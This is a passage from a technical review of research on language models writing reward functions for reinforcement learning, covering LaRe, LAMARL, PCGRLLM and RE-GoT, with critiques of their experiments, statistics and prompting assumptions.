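This depends on having both episodes. If the arm had only produced the successful one, w<sub>2</sub> = 0.025 and w<sub>4</sub> = 0 would fit just as well, and the arm would learn to hold on to the cup. Attempts where it did so would then return 0 and push w<sub>2</sub> back down. So the decoder can correct some of its own mistakes, provided the agent acts on them and the return differs from what the decoder predicted. If no attempt has succeeded yet, every return is 0, so a decoder that always outputs 0 fits perfectly and the agent would learn nothing from it.

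Qu and colleagues' main experiments avoid that difficulty. They add up each benchmark's dense, expert-written reward over the episode and give the agent the total at the end. Every episode therefore returns an informative number, but that number still comes from an expert's reward function. They also tried one sparse version, in which the reward showed only whether HalfCheetah had finished more than 500 units from the start. LaRe again did better than the methods they compared it with.

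Earlier methods also used this kind of loss, but they gave the decoder the raw state and action as input. Qu and colleagues show the weakness of that approach with a task in which an agent must find a hidden button that opens a door. A light switch is easier to reach, so many early successes happen with the light on. If the decoder's input includes the light, it may assign reward to the light being on, and the agent then wastes time on the switch. If GPT-4o leaves the light out of the factors, the decoder can't assign reward to it.

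The decoder can also use a factor that has the wrong sign. If returns tend to be higher when f2 is low, the decoder can learn to reward low values. It can't distinguish upright from upside down using f2, but it can using f1, because a robot balancing on its head would have its torso only about 0.24 metres up, based on the dimensions in the model file.

The best numerical evidence for the factors comes from comparing the decoder's rewards with the true ones, which the decoder never sees during training. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, LaRe's average error was 0.0002, against 0.004 for a decoder trained with the same loss on raw states. On HalfCheetah the errors were 0.7 and 9.6. A HalfCheetah return of 10,000, around the top of the range in Qu and colleagues' chart, averages 10 per step, so the raw-state decoder's error was roughly the size of a very good reward.

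HalfCheetah is a favourable case for LaRe because its true reward depends only on forward speed and motor effort, as the code in *Mujoco* shows. If the language model names those two quantities, the decoder has almost all the inputs it needs.

### What the regret bound assumes

Qu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for using factors. It concerns regret, the total return an agent loses over K episodes because it doesn't yet follow the best policy. They show that with high probability regret grows no faster than

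T‖D‖√K log(KT/δ)

where T is the length of an episode, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails and ‖D‖ is the number of distinct combinations of factor values. The bound for raw states has the same form, with the number of possible pairs of state and action in place of ‖D‖.

‖D‖ is the number of possible combinations of factor values. If we divided each quantity into ten levels, the humanoid's six factors would have 10<sup>6</sup> combinations, while its 376 state numbers and 17 motor commands would have 10<sup>393</sup>. Each extra factor would multiply the bound by ten. The proof also applies to an optimistic planner that estimates the reward by least squares, whereas the experiments use LaRe's neural networks. The result is therefore a reason to expect fewer inputs to help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained agents.

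It also rests on a strong assumption: some function f* must exist such that the true reward is exactly f*(φ(s,a)). In other words, the factors must contain everything that the reward depends on. We can check this for the humanoid, since the documentation and the model file give its true reward:

r = z/0.003 + 1 − 0.1‖a‖² − min(5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>‖F‖², 10)

where z is the height of the torso, a is the vector of motor commands and F collects the external contact forces on the body. A decoder can read z from f1. It can also recover the size of the motor commands from f6, as ‖a‖ = 1/f<sub>6</sub> − 1. But none of the six factors contains F. Two states can therefore agree on every factor and have different rewards, so the assumption fails on the paper's own example. (It also fails slightly because the reward uses the height after the action, while f1 uses the height before it.)

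Little of the reward is missing in this case. A contact force of 400 newtons reduces the reward by 0.08 per step, and the penalty can't exceed 10, while even a robot lying flat receives 35 per step for its height. But the omission is revealing because GPT-4o included a penalty for torque, which the task description mentioned, but not for contact forces, which the description left out.

A missing factor could do more harm in other cases. Suppose the return in the cup task included a large deduction for each glass the arm knocked over, but no factor referred to the glasses. The decoder could only attribute the deduction to factors that tended to accompany these accidents, such as fast movement. More data would not remove that error. If the agent settled on a worse policy as a result, it would lose about the same amount in every episode, so its regret would grow in proportion to K rather than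 √K.

### Training results

Qu and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robots: Reacher, HalfCheetah, the humanoid and Walker2d, a two-dimensional walking figure. They compared LaRe with five existing methods for dividing a return among the steps, running each method with five random seeds. LaRe did best on all four tasks. Qu and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

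Two of the comparisons isolate the contribution of the factors. Qu and colleagues built versions of LaRe from two existing methods, replacing only the raw-state input with GPT-4o's factors. Both versions beat the originals. Qu and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4o wrote a new function for each seed. If it did, the results cover variation in GPT-4o's answers as well as in training, and are better evidence of repeatability than OCALM's single reward per game.

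Agents trained with LaRe also matched those trained on the benchmark's dense reward, and did better on some tasks. Qu and colleagues suggest that factors such as stability help the agent in ways the benchmark's reward doesn't. This is possible, but the decoder learns to match returns that contain no separate credit for stability. The advantage could also have a simpler cause, such as a reward scale that suits the learning algorithm better. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

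LaRe scored higher than the other methods on the humanoid task, but most of the policies probably got the robot no further than sitting up, or kept it on its feet only briefly. The labels on the return axis of Qu and colleagues' humanoid chart stop at 140,000, which over an episode of 1,000 steps corresponds to an average torso height of about 0.42 metres. Judging by the dimensions in the model file, a robot that stood throughout would earn about 400,000, and one that sat upright on the floor about 155,000. The same applies to the agent trained on the true dense reward, so LaRe's factors are not obviously the cause.

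The multi-agent experiments used cooperative navigation and the predator task, each with 6, 15 and 30 agents. LaRe outperformed the other methods in all six settings, even in the predator task, where its factors correlated weakly with the reward. The decoder may need only one or two informative factors, even if the average correlation is poor. When Qu and colleagues gave every agent the average of the group's rewards at each step, performance dropped considerably, which means that much of the benefit came from distinguishing between agents. On three maps from the strategy game StarCraft, LaRe won more often than the other decomposition methods, although on one map all of them did worse than training on the dense reward.

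Since these benchmarks and their reward code are public, GPT-4o may have seen them in training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation for LaRe's results, Qu and colleagues invented a task in which three agents must form as large a triangle as possible without hitting obstacles. LaRe again beat the other methods and came close to the dense reward. This is good evidence that LaRe doesn't rely on memorised code, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o can discover factors, because the two obvious ones, area and collisions, are already in the task's goal.

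### What the ablations leave untested

Qu and colleagues removed or replaced most of LaRe's parts in turn. In one ablation, they dropped the decoder, used the episode returns to choose a plus or minus sign for each factor, and added up the signed factors. The agent still learned more than an agent that received only the return at the end of the episode. So the factors are useful even with very crude weights, as long as data can determine their signs. For the humanoid, a minus sign on f2 would be enough to stop that factor from favouring the floor.

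In another experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's function with a neural network that learned to compress the state into a few numbers. This version performed much worse than LaRe, which suggests that the benefit comes from what GPT-4o knows about the tasks and not just from having fewer inputs.

Merging several answers also worked better than using a single one. In an appendix, Qu and colleagues vary the number of answers on Walker2d and the humanoid and find that adding more makes little difference beyond a certain number. They use five for every task.

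The same appendix compares LaRe with having the language model write the whole reward, including how the factors combine. LaRe did consistently better, and Qu and colleagues conclude that a model may get the relationships between factors wrong. That fits the trouble with weights in the cup example. However, LaRe's decoder learns from the true return of every episode, which a fixed reward function doesn't use. The experiment shows that learning the combination from returns works better than guessing it, but not how LaRe would compare with a system such as Eureka, which also uses training results to revise its rewards. Qu and colleagues say that Eureka inspired the model-written reward they tested, but they describe no rounds of revision.

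None of these experiments changes the three-field prompt. Even the version without merging presumably has GPT-4o fill in "Understand" and "Analyze" before it writes the code. In the humanoid example, the first field mostly repeats the task description, while the second lists considerations that cover all six factors in the code. But GPT-4o might have written the same factors without this list, particularly as the prompt had already supplied the goal of standing and the warning about torque. Deleting the two fields and keeping everything else would be a simple test. LAMARL, a paper on a multi-robot system, runs a test of this kind on its own prompt.

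## LAMARL: a fixed list of questions, tested by removing it

In *LAMARL* (short for "LLM-aided multi-agent reinforcement learning"), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward for a task in which 30 simulated robots must assemble into a shape, such as a letter of the alphabet. The robots must fill the shape evenly without colliding. They all run the same policy, none has an assigned place, and each can sense only what is within 0.4 metres.

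The prompt has three parts: a description of the task, a list of questions to answer in order, and helper functions that engineers wrote in advance for the generated code to call. (In OCALM, the model had to write its own helpers.) After answering the questions, the model writes two Python functions, a reward and a simple controller. The controller, which Zhu and colleagues call the prior policy, picks a rough but sensible action for each robot. The model then checks whether the two functions cover everything in its answers and reports any problems to the user.

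### Four questions and a reward without weights

The table below gives the questions in shortened form, with the model's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which constraints may the robots have to satisfy? | Enter the region, avoid collisions, synchronise with neighbours, explore unoccupied cells |
| Which of these are basic and which are complex? | Exploring is complex and the other three are basic |
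| Which basic skills do the robots therefore need? | Moving towards the region, avoiding collisions, synchronising with neighbours |
| Which sub-goals define completion? | Enter the region, avoid collisions, explore unoccupied cells |

The prior policy handles only the basic constraints, which are those that take only a few simple steps to implement. It adds up three forces on each robot: one pulls the robot towards the region, one pushes it away from its neighbours, and one matches its movement to theirs so that the group oscillates less.

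The reward handles the sub-goals. Each becomes a factor that is 1 if the robot currently meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is their product:

r = f<sub>region</sub> × f<sub>no collision</sub> × f<sub>explored</sub>

A robot receives a reward of 1 when it is inside the region, clear of its neighbours and finished exploring, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no separate factor for even spacing, which is one of the aims of the task, although robots that keep moving into unoccupied cells will tend to spread out.

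This form has no weights to get wrong, and a high value for one factor can't compensate for a zero in another, as it could in the cup example. But the reward is sparse, so a robot heading straight for the region gets the same reward as one driving away from it.

The prior policy makes up for this. During training, the learning algorithm would normally adjust the policy to choose the action a with the highest Q, an estimate of the return that follows from that action. LAMARL has it maximise this instead:

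Q − α(a − a<sub>prior</sub>)²

Here a<sub>prior</sub> is the prior policy's action and α sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The robots therefore learn to approach the region even before they receive any reward for doing so.

### Removing the questions and the helper functions

Zhu and colleagues tested the prompt by having OpenAI's o1-preview generate functions with and without the questions and the helper functions. They counted a generation as successful if its policy and reward were logically consistent with the reference versions described above.

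| Prompt | Success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and helper functions | 68.5% | 62% to 75% |
| Helper functions only | 40.0% | 33% to 47% |
| Questions only | 2.5% | 1% to 6% |
| Neither | 1.0% | 0.3% to 4% |

The intervals are a calculation that assumes 200 trials for each prompt. The paper doesn't say whether its figure of 200 is per prompt or a total, but the percentages show that it is per prompt. A success rate of 68.5% is exactly 137 out of 200. If Zhu and colleagues had split 200 trials equally among the four prompts, each would have had 50, and no whole number of successes out of 50 gives 68.5%.

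With the helper functions in place, the questions raised the success rate by 28.5 points. The 95% interval is about 19 to 38 points, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the helper functions, the questions made no detectable difference, since five successes against two could easily be luck.

The helper functions mattered more than the questions, raising the success rate from 1% to 40% even when the questions were removed. According to the abstract, the structured prompt improved success rates by "28.5%-67.5%", but the upper figure compares the full prompt with one that has neither the questions nor the helper functions, so it doesn't measure the effect of the questions alone.

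This is a better test of prescribed steps than those in Language to Rewards and OCALM, because it varies the questions and the supplied functions separately and uses 200 generations per prompt. It is also a good measure of whether repeated samples agree. The result is not very reassuring, since almost a third of the generations failed even with the full prompt. The model's review of its own code might catch some of these failures, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often it did, or whether they counted successes before or after the review.

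### Agreement with a reference design

The 28.5 points are hard to interpret because a trial counted as a success only if both functions matched. A trial with a correct reward and a faulty prior policy would presumably count as a failure, so we don't know how often the reward alone was right.

The reference functions also came from the full prompt, which gives that prompt an advantage. The third and fourth questions lead the model to put basic skills in the policy and sub-goals in the reward. Without them, the model might write a reward that gives partial credit for approaching the region. Such a reward could train the robots equally well, or better, but its logic would differ from the reference's. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be sound designs. Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they judged consistency or give examples of the failures, so readers can't estimate how many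 were sound.

A generated reward can also match the reference reward, and so count as a success, without being a good reward. When Zhu and colleagues trained robots on the reference reward without the prior policy, the robots still collided and spaced themselves poorly on letters such as L and T after 4,000 episodes.

Of the five tests of reliability, the experiment measures agreement among samples and, indirectly, whether the factors look right to the researchers. It does not measure whether a policy trained on each reward succeeds. It covers only one task and one model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

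### What the trained robots achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained policies on the reference functions and compared them with three alternatives. The first, Mean-shift, is a controller that experts designed by hand for this task, and it needs no training. The second is reinforcement learning with a manually written reward. The third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour, in this case 1.5 million observation-action pairs from the Mean-shift controller.

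The table shows averages over all 26 letters. Coverage is the share of the shape's cells that the robots occupy. Uniformity is based on how much the robots differ in the number of cells nearest to them, so lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | 0.5837 | 0.1189 |
| Mean-shift controller | 0.5815 | 0.1211 |
| Manual reward | 0.5634 | 0.1533 |
| AIRL | 0.5411 | 0.1821 |

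No method could exceed roughly 79% coverage, so 58% is better than it sounds. Each robot occupies the cells within 0.1 metres of its centre, a circle that fills about 79% of a 0.2-metre square, and the set-up requires the shape to have at least that square's area for each robot.

LAMARL and the Mean-shift controller performed almost equally well. That is a respectable result for LAMARL, because Zhu and colleagues describe Mean-shift as the best existing method, and Mean-shift needs its settings adjusted for each shape. The controller did slightly better on the L and T shapes, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the generated reward. They report the spread over 300 time steps, not over separately trained policies, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

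The language model's reward is very similar to the manual one, so its advantage may not mean that the model wrote a better reward than the researchers did. The manual reward is also 1 when three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The robot must be inside the shape, avoid collisions, and be within 0.05 of the weighted centre of the cells around it. The third condition pushes the robot towards areas that other robots have left empty.

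The larger difference is that LAMARL had the prior policy and the manual-reward baseline did not. On the letter R, training on the generated reward settled at a uniformity of 0.11 after 720 episodes with the prior policy, and at 0.15 after 1,360 episodes without it. The manual reward, also without a prior policy, scored 0.13. These figures come from two different experiments, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.15 may mean little, but they don't suggest that the generated reward was better than the manual one.

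AIRL had no prior policy either, so that comparison has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the effects by training the manual reward with the prior policy and by running the prior policy alone, but they report neither experiment. They say that the prior policy can't complete complex tasks without the reward, which is plausible because the policy has no force for exploration.

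They also report that the prior policy improves sample efficiency by 185.9% on average, which overstates the gain. They divide the number of episodes needed without the prior policy by the number needed with it, which for the letter R gives 1,360/720, or 188.9%. A ratio of 185.9% means that training took about 1.86 times as many episodes without the prior policy, which most people would call an 86% improvement.

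Zhu and colleagues then ran all four methods on eight real robots. LAMARL formed every shape without collisions, Mean-shift had a slight spacing problem on the letter B, and the other two did visibly worse on R and T. The policies evidently work outside the simulator, but this experiment has the same confound.

### Whether reasoning models still need such prompts

The ablation used o1-preview, a reasoning model, so it is some evidence that LAMARL's questions help even models that might identify the constraints and sub-goals without being asked. But o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the result may not hold for them.

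Even before reasoning models, chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with symbolic reasoning, mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting improved performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

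To find out why, they then split mathematical and logical problems into planning and execution. For a word problem, the plan was a Python program to calculate the answer. Having the model write this plan and then state the answer directly gave only a small part of the benefit on many datasets. Most of the benefit came from working through the plan step by step, and passing the plan to a Python interpreter usually worked better still.

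A reward function is a program that the simulator executes, so if chain-of-thought prompting mainly helps with execution, it should help less with writing a reward than with solving an arithmetic problem. Written calculation could still help with choosing weights, as in the cup example, but LAMARL's questions involve no calculation, and its reward has no weights to calculate. Li and colleagues' experiments with ordinary programs suggest that planning can also help, since structured plans raised ChatGPT's scores even though Python executed the programs.

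The evidence on reasoning models bears more directly on the objection. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each per prompt. They compared instructions to think step by step and to answer directly. The step-by-step instruction raised the average scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by 2.9% and 3.1%, and lowered the score of a third, Gemini Flash 2.5, by 3.3%. It also made responses take 20% to 80% longer. The gains for models without built-in reasoning were larger, up to 13.5%.

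Meincke and colleagues also measured consistency by asking each question 25 times. The share of questions that Gemini Flash 2.5 answered correctly every time fell by 13.1% when it was told to think step by step. Gemini Pro 1.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar problem. A prompt can therefore make a model's answers less repeatable, which would be harmful when the model is writing reward functions.

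Later tests suggest the same thing, though none is conclusive. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) gave GPT-5 100 problems. GPT-5 solved 97 with no special prompt, 99 with simple chain-of-thought prompting, and 97 with a more constrained prompt that had given GPT-4o a 4-point advantage. Because GPT-5 missed only three problems without a special prompt, the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

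Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that worked examples can reduce a model's accuracy. Mathstral-7B, a small model trained for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% of the problems in GSM8K when given only the problem. Adding worked examples from the dataset reduced this to at most 74.2%, while adding "Let's think step by step" raised it to 86.1%. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. Most of the loss disappeared when the examples were the model's own solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, still gained 14 points from the instruction to think step by step. All the models tested are from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the paper is better evidence about the effect of specialised training than about how current frontier models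 behave.

### Task knowledge or an instruction to think

A defender of LAMARL could accept all of this and reply that its prompt, unlike "think step by step", contains information about the task. No model, however capable, can work out the name of a helper function by reasoning.

There is good evidence that supplying knowledge still helps recent models. The translation guide in BODHI is one example. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested this more broadly by giving AI agents "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of task. Across 87 tasks and 18 configurations, curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on average, and by at least 4.1 points in every configuration.

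Guidance that models write for themselves has done much worse. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate on SkillsBench by 1.3 points on average. *Skill∞* (2026), a more recent paper, reports pass rates on the same benchmark of 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with a self-generated skill and 56.4% with one curated by people. The paper's own method, which automatically optimises a skill from a generic starting text, reached 60.7%. So guidance can be useful without coming from a person, but just asking a model to write its own advice doesn't seem to be enough.

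These tests cover agents on tasks such as software engineering and office work, and none concerns rewards. But they fit one half of the LAMARL result well, because the helper functions are knowledge from outside the model and removing them was disastrous.

The reply is less convincing for the four questions, which contain almost no knowledge about robots or shapes. Zhu and colleagues say that the first four steps would apply to other tasks, and that a new task would need only minor changes to the question list and helper functions. That any changes are needed implies that the prompt also contains some task-specific guidance, which would be lost if the whole list were removed. The model produced the facts about collisions and unoccupied cells in its answers, so those answers are closer to self-generated guidance than to expert knowledge.

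The questions do describe the design the researchers want, which is a policy made of basic skills and a reward that checks sub-goals. The task itself doesn't dictate that division, so the description would help a reasoning model as much as any other model when success means reproducing the design. But a sentence or two could convey it without requiring written answers to four questions.

A useful follow-up would therefore give a current reasoning model the same task description and helper functions in every condition, and compare the questions with a short statement of what each function should contain. It would also judge each reward function by how well robots trained with it perform, which takes more computation but avoids penalising good designs that differ from the reference. In such a test, the questions would probably add much less than 28.5 points. Removing the helper functions would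 probably still hurt results, unless the model could write adequate replacements from the environment's code.

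## PCGRLLM and RE-GoT: chains, trees and graphs of reasoning compared

The LAMARL prompt takes the model through its questions once to produce one reward. In PCGRLLM and RE-GoT, two systems from 2025, the model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the reward based on what the agent learned. Both systems borrow terms from prompting techniques named after the shape of the reasoning, such as a chain, tree or graph.

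### Three shapes of reasoning

In a chain of thought, each step continues from the one before. Tree-of-thoughts prompting has the model write several alternative next steps, scores them and continues from the best. If that line later goes wrong, the search can return to an alternative it had set aside. Graph-of-thoughts prompting also lets a new step draw on several earlier ones. If each letter is a draft of a reward function, the shapes look like this:

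```
Chain:   A → B → C → D

Tree:    A → B             (worse, set aside)
         A → C → D         (better, continued)

Graph:   A → B
         A → C
         B and C → D       (merged)
```

Suppose that, in the cup task, an arm trained with draft B grasps well but doesn't let go, while one trained with draft C lets go but grasps poorly. With a tree, the model continues from whichever draft scored higher and loses what was good in the other. With a graph, the prompt can include both drafts and ask for a new one that keeps B's grasping factor and C's bonus for letting go.

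Trees and graphs both need a score for each draft, so every extra branch usually costs another training run.

### PCGRLLM: rewards for an agent that designs levels

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares chains, trees and graphs of reasoning for designing game levels. An agent starts with a random grid of 16 by 16 tiles and passes over it three times, choosing what to put on each tile it may change. A language model writes the agent's reward function from a one- or two-sentence story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat, pick up a key and escape through a door.

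An earlier system from the same group, which Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ChatPCG*, applied to multiplayer games, adjusted its rewards before training but never saw what the trained agent produced. PCGRLLM adds that information. Each draft goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a reward function, or revises an earlier one.
2. An agent acting at random plays one episode. The model sees the mean and spread of the rewards and the share that were zero, then adjusts the function. It does this five times.
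3. A new agent trains on the reward for 50 million steps and generates levels.
4. The model examines the levels and the reward code, picks one problem and proposes a fix.

The second step is meant to set the weights using data. But random play only shows how large the rewards are and how often they come, not which balance between them leads to good levels. In the sample Baek and colleagues print, the mean reward was −647. The model responded by raising some bonuses, but it also raised three penalties, which would tend to lower the mean further.

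The chain, tree and graph differ only in which earlier drafts the model is shown in the first step. In the chain, the model always revises the latest draft. In the tree, it revises the highest-scoring draft that doesn't yet have two revisions. The graph uses the same rule to select the draft to revise, but the prompt also includes the two best drafts so far with their scores. "Merging" here means that the model may borrow from those two drafts, since no separate procedure combines the code.

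### How a level earns its score

Baek and colleagues used four scenarios. The first requires a bat on the way to the key and door, and the second requires a bat and a scorpion there. In the third and fourth, a locked door must separate the player from treasure, and in the fourth a bat holds the key.

For the first two, a path-finding program finds the player's route to the key and then to the door. A monster within two tiles of the route counts as an encounter. The paper is inconsistent about how encounters are scored. Its formula divides the number of required monsters encountered by the number required, so extra monsters don't lower the score. Yet its worked example gives 0.67 to a level with a bat and a scorpion when the story required only a bat, because two of the three monster types are correctly present or absent. The experiments probably used the example's rule. In one condition,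 all five runs averaged exactly 0.333 on the bat scenario, which is the score levels with all three monsters would get under that rule.

For the other two scenarios, a level passes only if the player can reach a key, open the door with it and get to the treasure. Each draft's score is an average over 30 generated levels.

The sample reward in the paper instead gives bonuses for having exactly one key, for having at least one bat, one scorpion and one spider, and for placing the key less than five tiles in a straight line from the player or the door. None of its factors checks for a route, so a key sealed behind a wall can earn the full bonus. None of the four scenarios requires a spider. The third test of reliability applies again here, because each factor sounds relevant to a dungeon, but together they don't measure whether a level meets the story's requirements.

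The sample feedback also has problems. One of the model's proposed fixes was to call a function to evaluate the placement of keys and doors, but the model noted in a code comment that this function did not exist. The next draft would crash if it copied the line.

### The scores for each shape

The main experiments used GPT-4o, with six drafts per run and five runs per scenario. The table shows the scores after the sixth draft, alongside those for a human-written reward. Baek and colleagues normalised the scores before averaging them across scenarios. The bottom row gives the same average for Llama 3.2 90B, an open-weight model.

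| Scenario | Chain | Tree | Graph | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| Bat and scorpion | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.369 |
| Key, door, treasure | 0.793 | 0.413 | 0.873 | 0.007 |
| Bat, door, treasure | 0.067 | 0.573 | 0.467 | 0.033 |
| Average, GPT-4o | 0.281 | 0.353 | 0.420 | 0.422 |
| Average, Llama 3.2 90B | 0.598 | 0.466 | 0.513 | – |

With GPT-4o, the graph performed best and the chain worst, but with Llama the chain performed best and the tree worst. Baek and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the shapes for GPT-4o (p = 0.114 for graph against chain and p = 0.348 for graph against tree). These figures don't support their conclusion that the more advanced techniques play a crucial role.

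The first-draft results show how much of this could be luck. All three shapes should work the same way on the first draft, because there is nothing yet to branch from or merge. But the first drafts averaged about 0.16 in the chain and tree runs and 0.009 in the graph runs. In another experiment, Baek and colleagues varied the feedback given to the graph version, and the three sets of runs started at 0.367, 0.289 and 0.009 before the model received any feedback. Sets of runs that should be equivalent can therefore differ by 0.36, while the graph's final lead over the chain was only 0.14.

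Individual runs varied just as widely, even though the team set GPT-4o's temperature to 0 to reduce randomness. On the scenario with a bat and a scorpion, the chain had a mean of 0.140 and a standard deviation of 0.313. One run at 0.70 and four at zero would give those numbers. A single run would have had a good chance of producing nothing useful.

The claim that the system performs comparably to humans is also weaker than the nearly equal averages suggest. The human-written reward was perfect on the first scenario, where the graph version almost always failed, and close to useless on the last two, where the graph version did well. Baek and colleagues suggest that people are better at balancing several conditions and the model is better at spatial constraints. That is a reasonable guess, but two scenarios of each type are too few to confirm it.

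### Equal calls, unequal information

According to the published algorithm, PCGRLLM uses the same number of model calls for each reasoning shape it compares. Each draft takes one call to write the reward, five to adjust it and one for feedback. A run of six drafts takes 42 calls and 300 million training steps for every shape. With five runs in each of the four scenarios, that comes to six billion training steps per shape. The graph's prompts are longer because they contain extra drafts. Baek and colleagues ran everything on RTX 8000 GPUs and don't report how many hours the experiments took or what they cost in dollars.

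The comparison is uneven, however, because only the tree and graph use the path-finding program's score, which is also the score in the results table, to choose which draft to revise. The chain's average score peaked at 0.370 on the third draft and fell to about 0.29 on the sixth. Returning the best-scoring draft from each chain run would have given an average of at least 0.370, slightly more than the tree's sixth draft, though the tree and graph would also improve under this rule. A fair comparison would let every method return its best draft and would include six independent drafts with no revision.

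The source of the score matters because few tasks come with a path-finding program that can check the result. Baek and colleagues also tried having the language model score the levels. The tree improved from 0.001 for a single unrevised draft to 0.163 when it used the program's scores, but fell from 0.261 to 0.050 when it used the model's. The graph rose from 0.053 to 0.142 with the program's scores and fell from 0.125 to 0.069 with the model's. The choice of scorer should not affect the first draft, so some of the fall is probably due to lucky first drafts. Still, both searches ended up lower with the model's scores, and a tree has no obvious advantage over a chain if it picks the wrong branch.

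Showing the model more drafts tended to worsen results when the extra drafts were the worst so far, even though the prompt included their low scores. These differences weren't significant either, but the model apparently copied from the bad drafts instead of learning what to avoid.

The cycle of training and revision as a whole does seem to help. With GPT-4o, a single draft with no adjustment averaged between 0.001 and 0.053, while the full system averaged between 0.281 and 0.420. The difference was significant for the chain, tree and graph. It is less clear that the content of the feedback caused the improvement. The chain's final score was 0.284 with specific feedback on the levels, 0.365 with generic advice and 0.309 with no feedback, but the tree and graph did best with specific feedback.

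### RE-GoT: a graph of the task

RE-GoT ("Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts") appeared in September 2025 and was revised in February 2026. It writes reward functions for robot manipulation and uses its graph to describe the task: each node is a sub-goal, and each edge is the robot behaviour that leads from one sub-goal to the next. PCGRLLM instead uses its graph to search for a reward function, with complete reward drafts as nodes and edges showing which draft led to which.

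A system could use either kind of graph without the other. PCGRLLM summarises its first scenario as Player → Bat → Key → Door, which is close to a graph in RE-GoT's sense, but the prompt it prints gives the model only the story in words. So even if PCGRLLM had clearly shown that graphs work better than chains, that would not be evidence for RE-GoT's method, nor would good results from RE-GoT be evidence for PCGRLLM's.

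RE-GoT works in a loop. A language model turns the task into a graph with text attached to its parts, then writes a reward function from the graph. An agent trains on the reward. A vision-language model then analyzes videos of the agent's attempts and describes what went wrong, and the language model uses this description to revise its work without human involvement.

One of the test tasks is to store an item in a piece of storage furniture, which has six substeps. To see what a graph contributes, suppose that the furniture is a cupboard with a hinged door. An illustrative graph (not RE-GoT's own output) might be:

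| Behaviour (edge) | Sub-goal it leads to (node) |
|---|---|
| Move the hand to the handle | Hand at handle |
| Pull the door | Door open |
| Move to the item and close the fingers | Item held |
| Carry the item into the cupboard | Item inside |
| Open the fingers | Item released |
| Push the door | Door closed |

The nodes supply conditions that the code can test, and the edges suggest what to measure in the meantime. With distances in metres, all below 1, and `door_open` running from 0 to 1, the reward could be:

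```python
def reward(s):
    if s.item_inside:         # then release it and close the door
        return 6 + float(not s.item_held) - s.door_open
    if s.door_open < 0.9:     # reach the handle and open the door
        return s.door_open - norm(s.hand_pos - s.handle_pos)
    if not s.item_held:       # reach the item and grasp it
        return 2 - norm(s.hand_pos - s.item_pos)
    return 4 - norm(s.item_pos - s.inside_pos)   # carry it inside
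```

The door in this task is closed at the start and again at the end, so a reward that simply favoured an open door would wrongly discourage closing it at the end. The graph lists the sub-goals in order, which shows that the code must check where the item is before rewarding the door's position.

But the numbers 2, 4 and 6 are not in the graph, and the reward fails without them. With the hand on the handle and the door 89% open, the robot receives 0.89 per step. If it opened the door a little further and the item were half a metre away, it would receive −0.5 instead of 1.5, so it would learn to stop just before the door counted as open. As in the cup example, the model has to get these numbers right separately.

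### Results on RoboGen and ManiSkill2

Ten of the test tasks come from RoboGen, a system that generates robot tasks, builds simulated scenes for them and writes the training rewards. The baseline is rewards that a language model generated directly, and the table gives the success rates.

| Task | Substeps | Direct reward | RE-GoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close dispenser lid | 2 | 25.0% | 90.0% |
| Turn on lamp | 2 | 25.0% | 80.0% |
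| Rotate safe knob | 2 | 30.0% | 82.5% |
| Flush toilet | 3 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Tilt display screen | 3 | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| Close window | 4 | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Open both table doors | 4 | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Load dish into dishwasher | 6 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Store item in storage | 6 | 10.0% | 47.5% |
| Retrieve item from safe | 8 | 42.5% | 70.0% |

The average rises from 42.25% to 74.5%. RE-GoT reports this as an improvement of 32.25%, which is in percentage points; the relative gain is about 76%. The paper attributes the lack of progress on the dishwasher to the simulation, which places the dishwasher and desk so that the robot can't open the door fully, a problem no reward could fix.

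The gains are too large and too widespread to be mostly luck, unlike the differences between shapes in PCGRLLM. The three tasks with two substeps improved by 57.5 points on average, and the three with six or eight substeps by about 22, even though a graph would seem more useful for tasks with more substeps. For a task with two substeps, the "graph" is presumably little more than a short list. RoboGen also splits its tasks into substeps before it designs rewards, so if the direct rewards came from that process, they already benefited from a decomposition.

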